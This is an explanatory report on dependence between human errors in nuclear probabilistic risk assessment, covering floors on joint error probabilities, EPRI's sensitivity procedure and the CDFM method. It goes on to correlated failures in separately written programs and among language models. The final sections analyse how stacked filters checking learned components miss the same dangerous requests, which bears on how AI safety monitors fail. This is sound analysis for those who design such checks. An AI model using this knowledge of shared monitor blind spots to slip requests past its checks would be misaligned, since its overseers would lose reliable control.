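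*Solutions for Enhanced Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Tools and Methodologies* (Ulrich, Boring and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that analysts have to repeat after even minor changes to the PRA. They usually have to adjust joint HEPs and solve the model again several times before the results settle. High temporary HEPs drastically slow the search for combinations.

Ulrich and colleagues add that the usual ways of applying a floor make it harder to measure how much dependence contributes to risk. In the five-action example, the calculated joint HEP is 1E-10 with zero dependence and 6.25E-8 with low dependence. An analyst who switches between the two to see whether the choice matters gets the floor of 1E-5 both times and can't see that the calculated values differ by a factor of 625.

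### Inspection findings at shut-down plants

When NRC inspectors find a problem at a plant, NRC uses its Significance Determination Process to give the finding a color. Green means very low significance, with an increase in CDF below 1E-6 per year. White covers increases from 1E-6 to 1E-5, and yellow and red are more serious. A white finding can lead to extra inspections.

EPRI reported in 2010 that a minimum joint HEP of 1E-5 had caused difficulty in this process, especially for shutdown events. Events that NRC would otherwise have rated as very low risk became white findings. During shutdown, the response usually depends heavily on the operators, so the cut set may contain few equipment failures to lower its frequency.

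As an illustration, suppose that workers accidentally drain water from the cooling circuit of a shut-down reactor. In one such event in five, core damage would follow unless the crew took several actions. Their calculated joint HEP is 5E-7. Because the event has already happened, the analyst treats it as certain, and the probability of core damage is

0.2 × 5E-7 = 1E-7 without a floor

0.2 × 1E-5 = 2E-6 with a floor of 1E-5

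The finding would change from green to white. If the model contained six such combinations, the total would be 1.2E-5, and double counting would turn the white finding yellow.

EPRI does not report how many findings changed or identify the plants, so its account shows that the problem exists but not how large it is. Some of the white findings may have been right. EPRI notes that human action may have contributed to the shutdown event. If the crew drained the water because it misread the level, the same misreading could delay its response. A joint HEP of 5E-7 would then be much too low, and the floor would move the rating in the right direction. But the floor would also raise the rating of an event caused by a broken valve in full view of an alert crew, where a very low joint HEP may be justified. The exceptions in NRC's current handbook let NRC analysts distinguish such cases.

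### The four-step procedure

EPRI published its alternative in 2016 in report 3002003150, which covers dependence analysis and the use of a floor. Presley and colleagues summarize the report and treat the limit on human performance as an uncertainty to examine for each decision, as with other major uncertainties in a PRA.

First, the analyst evaluates the decision with a best-estimate model that includes a structured dependence analysis but no floor, unless a floor is used as a screening value in place of a detailed analysis. In the example with 20 combinations, the proposed change would raise the CDF by 20 × 0.1 × 6.25E-8 = 1.25E-7 per year, which is very small by the NRC's standard.

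Second, the analyst solves the model again with a floor on every identified combination, including those that truncation removed from the first result. If the new result still meets the criteria for the decision, the analyst documents the test and stops. In the example, a floor of 1E-5 gives an increase of 2E-5 per year, so the analyst has to continue.

Third, the analyst identifies the accident sequences behind the increase. The analyst first checks the parts of each cut set other than the joint HEP, to confirm that the upset and the equipment failures would require the operators to act. The next step is to identify the initiating events and safety functions involved. Some combinations, such as failures to remove heat from the fuel, can appear after almost every kind of upset, while failures to restore electrical power usually matter only after a loss of power. In the example, the analyst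 would find that all 20 combinations concern one upset and one function, which would alert them to the double counting.

Fourth, the analyst writes an operational narrative for the decision-maker, with a timeline of the accident and an explanation of how procedures and working practices would keep a single cause from defeating all the actions. The decision-maker weighs it alongside the plant's other layers of protection, safety margins and performance monitoring. If the remaining uncertainty is acceptable, the analyst documents it and stops. Otherwise the plant can propose a compensatory measure, such as an additional independent instrument. Operations staff can also use the narrative to find procedures or exercises that need work.

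The value for the second step depends on the kind of accident:

| Accidents in the model | Suggested minimum for the sensitivity run |
|---|---|
| Internal events, such as equipment failures and pipe breaks | 1E-5 or 1E-6 |
| External hazards, such as earthquakes | Graded, with a higher minimum for very severe hazards |
| Extremely long time windows, as in some shutdown accidents | 1E-6 |

The graded minimum for earthquakes makes sense because a stronger earthquake is more likely to injure staff, block routes through the plant and damage several instruments at once. Presley and colleagues suggest no numbers for the grades. For long time windows, they say that values below 1E-6 are difficult to justify empirically. This is also true of 1E-5, which would take about 300,000 trials without a joint failure to confirm. In the illustration of the drained reactor, a minimum of 1E-6 would give 2E-7,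 and the finding would stay green.

Presley and colleagues find 1E-5 and 1E-6 convenient because both match common decision thresholds, but this match can also cause problems. If an upset occurs once a year and only operator actions can prevent core damage, a single combination at a floor of 1E-5 adds 1E-5 per year to the core damage frequency. The floor alone would then produce the largest increase that NRC normally considers.

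### How well the procedure works

The procedure solves the ranking problem in the main model. Sequences with more chances to recover keep their lower values, and the floor does not affect the importance of the equipment. The second run still counts shared causes several times, but the error does less harm there, because a decision that passes with an inflated CDF would also pass with a correct one. If the decision fails, the analyst can use the third and fourth steps to look for the reason. Importance measures need more care, because an inflated total can make equipment look less important than it is, as well as more important. An analyst who is sorting equipment should compare both runs rather than rely on the second.

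The main weakness is that the best-estimate result again depends entirely on the dependence analysis, and doubts about that analysis were one of the reasons for having a floor. In the process Ulrich and colleagues describe, a program orders the actions by the time of their cues and assigns a level of dependence to each pair. The program does not account for the accident in which the actions occur, so analysts correct its results by hand. A correction normally applies to that pair throughout the model, even in accidents where it is wrong.

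The reviews also tend to catch joint HEPs that are too high rather than those that are too low. Ulrich and colleagues report that review meetings generally concentrate on the combinations that contribute most to risk, and that analysts then look for ways to refine their dependence levels. A combination whose joint HEP is too low contributes little to the results, so it is easily missed, and without a floor nothing in the main model makes it more visible.

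The second run partly corrects this only if it changes the decision. Suppose that an upset occurs once in 20 years, and that an analyst treats three actions with an HEP of 0.01 as independent when they have low dependence. The increase in CDF is 0.05 × 1E-6 = 5E-8 per year in the main model and 0.05 × 1E-5 = 5E-7 per year with the floor. Both are below the limit of 1E-6 per year, so the analyst stops. The correct figure is 0.05 × 2.5E-5 = 1.25E-6 per year, which is above the limit. A permanent floor of 1E-5 would also have given a result below the limit, so the procedure is no worse than the floor in this case.

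The two approaches differ more when people use the main model without running the test. A permanent floor protects every use of the PRA, including quick calculations by someone who knows nothing about its dependence analysis. The four steps assume a specific decision, a decision-maker and time to write a narrative, so they suit a single application for a plant change better than a program that recalculates risk whenever equipment goes out of service.

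The narrative can be more persuasive than it deserves to be. EPRI anticipated in 2010 that discussions about a disputed minimum would center on the story analysts create to justify it. If the analyst who judged the actions nearly independent also writes the narrative, it may repeat the original mistake in more detail. But other people can check the narrative's claims, for example by asking an operator whether a second crew member really watches the tank level. They can't check a joint HEP of 6.25E-8 from the number alone.

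Grobbelaar and colleagues had gone further in 2014, when they considered a floor generally unnecessary in PRAs with a detailed dependence analysis and necessary only in simpler PRAs without one. Three of the four also co-wrote the 2016 paper, which still keeps the floor out of the main model but adds the sensitivity run.

The 2024 PRA standard's requirement to define a floor value may make this position harder to defend. Thornsbury and colleagues put the floor directly in the model in their own method. A plant that follows the 2016 procedure does define a value, but only for the second run, and a reviewer could reasonably question whether this is enough.

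### Other approaches the authors accept

Presley and colleagues say their procedure is one possible solution and that others may be reasonable. A plant can keep a floor in its main model if the floor does not greatly affect the calculation. It can also lower the floor for selected combinations, as some plants have done, if those combinations dominate the results only because of the floor and a qualitative review finds them negligible. Or it can use EPRI's graded minimums from 2010.

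Lowering the floor for selected combinations is probably the best of these for a plant whose reviewers distrust its dependence analysis. The floor still applies to any combination that nobody has examined closely, and the plant has to justify each exception. But analysts have a motive to examine only the combinations that block a decision. The rest keep their artificial values, so their ranking relative to one another stays distorted. Double counting also remains wherever several combinations share a cause, unless the analyst models that cause as a single event.

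## Can the floor be modeled as a single shared event?

Yes, an analyst can put one event into the PRA that makes almost every operator action fail. The software then counts the floor once for each accident instead of once for each combination of human failures. EPRI included such an event in Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM), a dependence method it published in final form in November 2025. With this method, most of the joint HEP usually comes from causes the analyst has to name, and EPRI's values for one of those causes are well above 1E-5.

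### Grouping actions by what could defeat them all

With CDFM, analysts start from the operators' tasks instead of searching the cut sets for combinations of human failures. Thornsbury and colleagues describe two kinds of action group. One contains the actions that serve the same safety function, such as the three ways of removing heat in the feedwater example. The other contains the actions that keep a support system running, such as the service water that cools pumps and diesel generators, and these actions usually share a set of procedures.

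Each group gets one dependent combination event (DCE), in which a shared cause makes every action in the group fail. The analyst writes a narrative of how this would happen, such as a crew becoming so absorbed in one alarm that it ignores the falling water level. The narrative must explain why every action in the group fails, and it also identifies something the plant can fix.

The DCEs must be independent because the software multiplies their probabilities when two of them appear in the same cut set. Two groups are more likely to be independent if their actions belong to different phases of the response, serve different goals, or are separated by a shift change or a successful action. If two narratives share a cause, the analyst moves actions between the groups or merges them.

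Modeling the floor as a single shared event follows the treatment of common cause failure in equipment. When one defect could disable three similar pumps, analysts add a single event that fails all three. EPRI argued in 2010 that treating human failures similarly would be more realistic. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) HRA Dependency Methodology* (Gunter, Thornsbury and colleagues, 2026) divides each human failure into three parts: an independent part, such as a slip in carrying out a step; the DCE, for known shared causes; and the unanalyzed dependencies contribution event (UDCE), for all the shared causes that nobody has analyzed. The floor is the probability of the UDCE.

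Any of these parts can make the action fail on its own, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate. The same DCE appears under every action in its group, and the same UDCE appears under almost every action in the response to an accident.

### Why the floor counts only once

Let A, B and C be the independent failures of three actions, and let U be the UDCE. Leaving the DCE aside for the moment, all three actions fail if

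(A or U) and (B or U) and (C or U)

Multiplying this out gives eight combinations. One of them is "A and B and C". The other seven all contain U, for example "A and B and U". But U alone makes all three actions fail, whether or not A and B occur, so these seven reduce to U:

(A and B and C) or U

The joint HEP therefore follows the earlier formula for a cause that defeats every action, with the probability of U in place of q.

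Now suppose that A, B and a fourth failure, D, would also lead to core damage after the same upset. The result is

(A and B and C) or (A and B and D) or U

U still appears only once, and would even with a thousand combinations. The software can simplify this way because U has the same name everywhere in the model. Under the older practice, each combination had its own entry for the floor. EPRI's 2010 idea was to share an event within one function, and the UDCE extends this across functions.

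The previous section's example had 20 combinations after an upset that occurs once in ten years. A UDCE of 1E-5 would remove the double counting in that example, but all five actions in each combination restore cooling, so they would also share a DCE. The table uses the two values that EPRI recommends for a crew that concentrates on the wrong problem, and the independent failures add almost nothing.

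| Treatment of the 20 combinations | Frequency per year |
|---|---|
| Floor of 1E-5 on each combination | 2E-5 |
| UDCE of 1E-5 only | 1E-6 |
| UDCE of 1E-5 and DCE of 5E-5 | 6E-6 |
| UDCE of 1E-5 and DCE of 5E-4 | 5.1E-5 |

Removing the double counting therefore does not always lower the CDF. The CDF in the last row is more than twice the inflated figure from the older practice, because the named cause is 50 times as likely as the floor.

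The shared event also shows how much of the result depends on the floor. If cut sets containing U make up 10% of the CDF, 10% of the estimate comes from unidentified causes. To test a different floor, the analyst changes one probability instead of thousands of replacement rules. The UDCE's contribution is proportional to its probability, so lowering the probability from 1E-5 to 1E-6 cuts the contribution to a tenth.

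The UDCE also reduces the truncation problem. Like a floor on each combination, it keeps the four-action feedwater sequence in the results, but the analyst does not first have to solve the model with artificially high HEPs.

### Putting a number on a shared cause

EPRI offers two ways to estimate the probability of a DCE. In Approach 1, the analyst uses the lowest cognitive failure probability in the group. A cognitive failure is a failure by the crew to notice, diagnose or decide, rather than a mistake in carrying out the action. If the values are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005, the DCE's probability is 0.001. The reasoning is sound as long as every value includes the shared cause, because a cause that defeats all the actions can't be more likely than the least likely of those failures. The analyst must also have worked out the values in similar detail. As a first check, they should differ by no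 more than a factor of ten.

In Approach 2, the analyst calculates the DCE with the same method used for the individual actions. With EPRI's decision trees, the analyst goes through mechanisms such as misleading instruments, a missed alarm or a skipped procedure step, and counts only those that would cause every action in the group to fail.

Sometimes none of them would, so the analyst adds a mechanism that the decision trees leave out, in which the crew misjudges the situation and works on the wrong problem. Thornsbury and colleagues consider every combination of actions vulnerable to this in principle. They recommend a probability of 5E-4 if the crew has less than an hour to recover and 5E-5 if it has more. These values are 50 and 5 times the old floor of 1E-5.

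Thornsbury and colleagues set the short-term value at ten times the long-term value. Analysts generally assume that extra staff and the emergency response team would correct nine out of ten such mistakes, but these people may not arrive within an hour.

The long-term value is open to question. It is five times EPRI's 2010 low-dependence minimum for actions that serve different functions, but half the corresponding minimum (1E-4) for several ways of performing one function, which many DCEs cover.

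The analyst adds the mechanism if the other mechanisms give a negligible result or do not apply. Taken literally, this rule would give a DCE of 1E-4 to a short-term group with one known weakness contributing 1E-4 and, oddly, a higher DCE of 5E-4 to a group with no known weakness. Analysts could avoid this by adding the mechanism to every group, unless their method already includes it. Models based on response time already include it because they estimate the probability that the crew fails, for any reason, to respond in time.

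### Seven actions that protect the pump seals

The published example concerns the large pumps that circulate water through a pressurized water reactor. Seals around the pump shafts keep the water from leaking, and they need constant cooling. Charging pumps inject cool water into the seals, and a separate component cooling water circuit cools the pump's thermal barrier. If both kinds of cooling fail, the crew has to restore one of them and stop the large pumps before the seals are damaged and the reactor loses coolant.

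Thornsbury and colleagues sorted the plant's operator actions into 27 categories and looked for those that protect the seals. Three came from the category for seal cooling and four from other categories. One of the four was starting a fan in the service water cooling tower. It had no closer connection to any other action in the model, but its link to the seals is indirect and its time limit matches theirs only by coincidence, so another analyst could reasonably have left it out.

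| Action the crew fails to take | Time available (minutes) | Cognitive failure probability | Total HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the reactor coolant pumps, late | 30 | 1.4E-4 | 5.7E-4 |
| Start a cooling tower fan | 30 | 4.4E-4 | 9.3E-4 |
| Stop the reactor coolant pumps, early | 16 | 1.4E-3 | 1.8E-3 |
| Start the standby component cooling pump | 13 | 2.0E-3 | 3.7E-3 |
| Start an alternative charging pump | 10 | 2.7E-2 | 3.5E-2 |
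| Switch the charging pumps to another tank | 10 | 2.7E-2 | 3.5E-2 |
| Line up the safety-grade charging path | 10 | 2.7E-2 | 3.5E-2 |

Approach 1 gives 1.4E-4, the cognitive failure probability for stopping the pumps late. The highest value in the group is about 190 times larger, so the group fails the check for similar values. Thornsbury and colleagues still think the result could be acceptable. The only cognitive failure in their analysis of the late stop is skipping a procedure step, which a crew might do if it were busy with something else. The highest values reflect the ten-minute time limits, not excessive caution.

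In Approach 2, no set of instruments and no procedure step was common to all seven actions. Several alarms would warn the crew, and a decision takes only a minute or two of the 17 minutes available on average. That left misplaced priorities as the shared cause, with a probability of 5E-4.

The two results differ by a factor of 3.6. Thornsbury and colleagues would choose between them by comparison with other DCEs and with plant experience, such as a fire at the H.B. Robinson plant during which the crew neglected seal cooling. Gunter and colleagues choose 5E-4, which seems better because all seven actions are due within half an hour and the Robinson fire shows that a crew can overlook the seals. But a single event is weak evidence for whether the probability is closer to 5E-4 or 1.4E-4.

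The chosen value is higher than the cognitive failure probabilities of two actions in the group. This is possible only because the decision trees omit misplaced priorities as a cause of failure. Adding the DCE therefore also changes the HEPs of single actions. If the analyst keeps the late stop's original HEP of 5.7E-4 as the independent part, its total HEP almost doubles, to about 1.07E-3.

Gunter and colleagues compare their result with the older dependence levels. These would give joint HEPs from 4.65E-4 to 1.7E-2, depending on which of the seven failures occur together, so 5E-4 is near the bottom of the range. Suppose that two of the ten-minute actions appear in one cut set. High dependence gives 0.035 × 0.5 = 0.0175. With the DCE, and the full HEPs as the independent parts, the result is

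0.035 × 0.035 + 0.0005 = 0.0017

which is a tenth of the older value. The lower figure is right if the only link between the two actions is one that affects all seven. But the three ten-minute actions all keep the charging water flowing, under the same time pressure. A cause that defeats those three without preventing the crew from stopping the pumps is not part of this DCE.

### Whether the groups are independent

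A wrong grouping can matter more than the choice between the two approaches. Suppose a cut set requires the crew to fail at both seal cooling and feedwater, with several actions in each group and less than an hour for recovery. If each group has a DCE of 5E-4 for misplaced priorities, the software multiplies them to get 2.5E-7, so a UDCE of 1E-5 determines the result. But a crew preoccupied with a fire could neglect both functions for the same reason. The joint HEP would then be close to 5E-4, about 50 times what the model gives.

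Comparing the narratives should reveal such a link, and the analyst could merge the two groups. It is hard to know where to stop merging, though, because misplaced priorities could affect any combination of actions. Merging every group that shares this cause would soon leave a single DCE for the whole plant. A separate event for misplaced priorities, shared across functions, would represent the cause better, but the analyst would need to judge how many functions one distraction could affect.

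CDFM underwent a peer review for newly developed methods in April 2026, according to Thornsbury and colleagues (Gunter and colleagues give March). The reviewers found no fundamental flaw. They identified the grouping of actions as the method's main novelty and asked for more documentation of its technical basis. They considered the method applicable to all kinds of accidents, but suggested more testing and guidance for external hazards. In earthquake models, for example, analysts multiply each HEP by a factor for the severity of the shaking. If they raised those HEPs tenfold but left the DCE at 5E-4, a distracted crew would be no more likely in the model after a severe earthquake than after an ordinary pump failure.

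The final review contains 11 findings. EPRI's register of new methods, *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, lists them as "being closed". The register also includes a competing method from June 2025, All Credible Dependency Combinations in Tree, in which analysts likewise put joint HEPs directly into the fault tree.

Ferrante (2026) reports in *EPRI Activities for WGRISK Meeting* that EPRI has tried CDFM on one full plant model covering internal events, fires and floods, on another fire model, and on parts of two more. Some of the analysts had little experience of human reliability analysis. Ferrante says they need to update the dependence analysis only when they add or significantly change an HFE, whereas the older process required an update whenever the cut sets changed. Gunter and colleagues add that CDFM prevents a fault in some older models, where the calculated risk falls when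 a system is taken out of service. Neither presentation reports how much CDFM changed the plants' CDF. Two utilities are running their own trials in 2026 and plan to have them peer reviewed in 2027.

### One floor for actions many hours apart

The Boolean reduction corrects the counting, but the plant still has to define the UDCE's probability under requirement HR-G7, with no better technical basis than it had for the old floor. That probability also affects more of the model than the old floor did, because the UDCE is added to single actions as well as to combinations. If the true HEP for cooling the suppression pool is 1E-6, adding a UDCE of 1E-5 makes the modeled value 1.1E-5. An analyst could omit the UDCE from such an action, since the method places it under almost all actions.

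A single UDCE also assumes that the unknown cause lasts for the whole accident. In the earlier example of a small leak, the crew failed at rapid cooling and, several hours later, at recirculation, with HEPs of 0.0001 and 0.001. EPRI's 2010 tests allowed a joint HEP of 1E-7 if the crew had succeeded at another action in between. Adding a UDCE of 1E-5 that fails both actions raises the joint HEP to 1.01E-5, about 100 times higher, even if a new shift has taken over. A heart attack in the first hour would not stop the next shift from starting recirculation, though a wrong procedure or a badly calibrated instrument still could.

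An analyst could instead use a separate event for each shift. With U1 under the first action and U2 under the second, both at 1E-5, the joint HEP is

(0.0001 + 0.00001) × (0.001 + 0.00001) = 1.1E-7

and the floor has almost disappeared. A third event under both actions, for causes that outlast a shift change, would restore a lower one. At 1E-6 it would bring the joint HEP to about 1.1E-6. This is more realistic than a single UDCE, but the analyst now has three probabilities to defend, and no data to support any of them.

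## Do separate checks on software and learned components fail together?

Separate checks on software and learned components often fail together. Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and different language models tend to make the same mistakes. This is easier to study in computers than in control room crews, because a researcher can run the same million cases through every program and count the joint failures.

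A learned component is a part of a system whose behavior comes from training on data, such as a classifier or a language model. Suppose three filters check such a component, and each lets through 1% of dangerous requests. Multiplying these rates, as in the example of three operator actions, gives one joint miss (a dangerous request that every filter fails to catch) per million dangerous requests. If the filters tend to fail on the same requests, joint misses will be more common.

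### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams independently write their own version of a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and usually takes the majority answer. Engineers were already using pairs of programs in the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. On the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, signals turned red if two programs gave different outputs. The expected gain in reliability rested on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

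Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss their work with one another. To be accepted, each program had to pass 200 random tests. The set was different for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

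Knight and Leveson's experiment produced 27 versions of a program, 9 from Virginia and 18 from California. They ran each version on the same million random inputs and compared its output with that of a reference program, which had already gone through several million tests. Each run produced 241 results, and a version failed on that input if any of them was wrong.

The programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But 1,255 of the inputs caused more than one program to fail. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. Two of the inputs caused eight programs to fail.

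When any one alarm is enough, a stack of checks fails only if every check fails. Knight and Leveson's totals can also show how often this would happen. For example, an input that defeated four versions defeated every member of four groups of three. Adding up all such cases and dividing by the 2,925 possible groups of three gives the average probability that a whole group fails. The table compares this with the product of the versions' separate failure rates.

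| Versions in the group | Probability that all fail | Product of the separate rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3E-5 | 3.6E-7 | 36 |
| 3 | 1.1E-6 | 1.6E-10 | 7,000 |
| 4 | 9.4E-8 | 5.7E-14 | 1.6 million |

A group of three versions was still about 640 times less likely to fail completely than a single version, which failed with an average probability of 7.0E-4. But when two or three versions had failed on an input, the next one also failed about 8.5% of the time, slightly more than the 5% nuclear analysts use for low dependence. Adding a third or fourth version therefore reduced the joint probability by a factor of about 12, compared with more than a thousand if the versions had failed independently.

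Groups varied widely around these averages. More than half of the groups of three included one of the six versions that never failed, so they had no joint failures. But versions 12 and 14 failed on all 71 of the inputs on which version 7 failed, so adding them to version 7 would have prevented none of its failures. The probability that all three failed together was 7.1E-5, while the product of their separate failure rates is 4E-11. A floor of 1E-5 would still have been too low by a factor of seven.

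### Why the programmers made the same mistakes

About half of the 45 faults in the programs affected two or more versions. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by looking at the angle between them, but forgot that this angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees. This fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and all 37 were among the 231.

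Separating the programmers did not prevent common faults. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved versions from both universities. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and that programmer's version also shared several faults with others.

Knight and Leveson offer two explanations for shared failures. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Or people may make many mistakes that nobody else makes, but compilers and tests catch most of these and leave the common ones. If the second explanation is right, ordinary testing makes each program more reliable but also makes the remaining failures more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in a mathematical model. A developer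 who corrects two classifiers using the same list of missed cases may face the same trade-off.

The experiment covered one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson say they do not know whether the result extends to other programs. They also defined failure broadly, so two versions could fail on the same input by getting different intermediate results wrong, and neither mistake necessarily changed the decision to launch. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. The objections about realism are fair, but they mostly concern how large the effect would be elsewhere, since a tenfold excess in a million tests is far too large to be chance.

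Cost used to limit the use of N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. But lower costs do not make the versions independent. Different people wrote the 27 versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment, whereas a single language model that writes 27 versions may repeat the same mistakes in all of them.

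### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programs can fail together although their authors never communicate. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the proportion of all the programmers who might have written the program whose version would fail on x. An easy input has a θ near 0, and an input that most people would get wrong has a θ above 0.5. If two versions come from programmers picked at random, then

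probability that one version fails = mean of θ

probability that both fail = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The averages are taken over the inputs the program receives in use. The rule is the same as the earlier one for crews working under varying conditions, with hard inputs in place of bad situations. Two versions therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee stress that a low failure rate is not evidence of independence, which depends on how much θ, the proportion of versions that fail on a given input, varies between inputs. In one of their illustrations, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail. The others each cause between 1% and 10% of versions to fail, and only one input in 100,000 reaches 10%. A single version then fails with a probability of 2E-4. If two versions failed independently, the probability of both failing would be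 4E-8. The mean of θ² is instead 6E-6, about 150 times higher, even though no input causes more than a tenth of the versions to fail.

In the same illustration, a majority vote among five versions is about a hundred times less likely to fail than a single version. If the versions failed independently, it would be more than 100,000 times less likely to fail. To get the failure probability below 1E-9, the system would need 17 versions instead of 5.

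A majority vote can also fail more often than a single version. If an input defeats 60% of all possible versions, a single version fails on it 60% of the time, and a majority of three fails 65% of the time. All three fail only 22% of the time. When any one alarm can stop a dangerous request, adding another check never increases joint misses, although it adds false alarms.

As the number of versions grows, the probability that they all fail falls toward the share of inputs with θ equal to 1, the inputs on which every version anyone would write fails. Adding versions cannot lower the probability below this share, just as adding operator actions cannot lower the joint error probability below the probability of a cause that makes them all fail. A mistake in the specification would create such inputs if every programmer followed it faithfully.

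### Making the checks differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programmers come from the same population and are free to choose their methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to versions that their authors have to develop in different ways. Each method then has its own θ. For methods A and B,

probability that both fail = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

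The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose two kinds of input are equally common. Method A fails on 1.9% of the first kind and 0.1% of the second, and method B does the reverse. Each fails on 1% of inputs overall.

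| Pair of versions | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| Both use method A | 1.8E-4 |
| Independent | 1E-4 |
| One uses A and the other uses B | 1.9E-5 |

The mixed pair fails together about a tenth as often as two versions that use the same method, even though all the versions are equally reliable on their own. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* finds the same possibility in a model of hardware redundancy. The advantage depends on the two methods having different weaknesses, which keeping two teams apart does not ensure. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately but were free to choose the same approach.

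This is a reason to combine different kinds of check on learned components. If a company uses a language model to look for fraudulent invoices, a second language model reading the same text may find the same forgeries convincing. A fixed limit on payment size does not depend on the text, so it would still catch a well-written forgery for a large sum, but it lets every small payment through. If the most convincing forgeries are for small sums, the covariance is positive, and a model and the limit together miss more forgeries than the product of their miss rates implies. A developer has to find out which cases each check misses before claiming any benefit from their differences.

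### Limits that a nuclear regulator sets

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explicitly limits the reliability that a plant may claim for redundant equipment. In *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, revised January 2020), ONR states that plants should generally claim no fewer than one common-cause failure per 100,000 demands. This matches NRC's suggested minimum for operators, and it too rests on judgment. ONR calls it the best limit that current data and methods could reasonably support for a simple system, and suggests that one in 10,000 or one in 1,000 may be more suitable for complex or novel systems. It would consider a lower figure in exceptional cases, if a plant had enough good data.

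ONR gives a typical range of 1E-3 to 1E-5 for this limit in its guide for inspectors, *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023). It explains that adding redundancy eventually stops improving the reliability claim, because the redundant parts share causes of failure.

The limits for software are stricter. They appear in another guide, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023).

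| Equipment | Lowest failure probability per demand that ONR generally accepts |
|---|---|
| One computer-based system, without a special justification | About 0.3 |
| Several low-integrity computer-based systems, taken together | About 0.1 |
| One computer-based safety system, with the best justification now possible | 1E-4 |

The middle row is the closest nuclear parallel to a stack of weak checks. It covers systems such as plant controls, which affect safety but do not exist mainly to protect the plant. If each system had a failure probability of 0.3, the product would be 0.027 for three systems and 0.008 for four. ONR would still allow a claim of only about 0.1 for the whole group. It is concerned that many small credits can add up to an unreasonably large one, and that it is hard to tell whether the software in several systems could fail in the same way. Claiming more credit requires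 showing that each system meets the standards for safety systems.

Where common causes prevent a system from being reliable enough, ONR asks for at least two independent safety measures and does not expect plants to overcome this limit by adding more software. If a plant needs several different systems for its most important safety functions and one is computer-based, at least one other should work without a computer. This is a practical form of the diversity in Littlewood and Miller's model.

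The Sizewell B reactor is a practical example of such a limit. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), the software in its main protection system originally had to achieve a failure probability of 1E-4 per demand. A sensitivity study of the plant's risk assessment then showed that 1E-3 would still be tolerable, and the regulator accepted that figure instead.

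The much lower joint probabilities that come from multiplication would be even harder to prove. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. By the same calculation as for simulator trials, confirming a joint probability of 1E-9 would take three billion tests without a joint failure, 3,000 times as many tests as Knight and Leveson ran.

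### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same question for learned components. Its main measure, for multiple-choice questions, is how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. This measure leaves out the many questions on which two good models agree simply because both are right. A related measure by Goel and colleagues (2025) also accounts for agreement on correct answers and the probabilities that the models assign to each answer.

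The models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when the models share a developer or base architecture, or when they are individually accurate. Using models from different developers should therefore help, but less so if those models are all accurate. The paper also measures overall agreement and agreement when at least one of the two models is wrong, with similar results.

Part of the effect may come from the questions. According to the paper, some questions are harder than others, and some wrong answers are closer to correct, so better models may choose them. An error in the answer key would also make two accurate models look wrong in the same way. But correlation caused by hard questions is still real for someone who relies on the models as checks. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, failures coincide because of such difficulty.

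If better models make more similar errors, improving each check will reduce joint misses by less than the individual miss rates suggest. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and the second misses 20% of those that get past the first. The joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. The developer then replaces both with filters that each miss only 2%, but the new second filter misses half of what the new first one misses. The joint rate is now 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, so it has only halved, although each filter's own miss rate fell by a factor of five. Multiplying the separate rates would have predicted a 25-fold reduction, from 1% to 0.04%.

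### The same wrong answer and the joint miss

Agreeing on wrong answers differs from failing on the same cases. The table shows two pairs of models. Each model answers 10,000 four-option questions and gets 1,000 wrong.

| | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Agreement when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Second pair | 500 | 167 | 33% |

The second pair is more dangerous in a stack of checks, even though the first pair looks far more alike on the paper's main measure. The models in the first pair are both wrong on 100 questions, exactly as many as independence predicts. The models in the second pair are both wrong five times as often, although their wrong answers agree no more than random guesses would.

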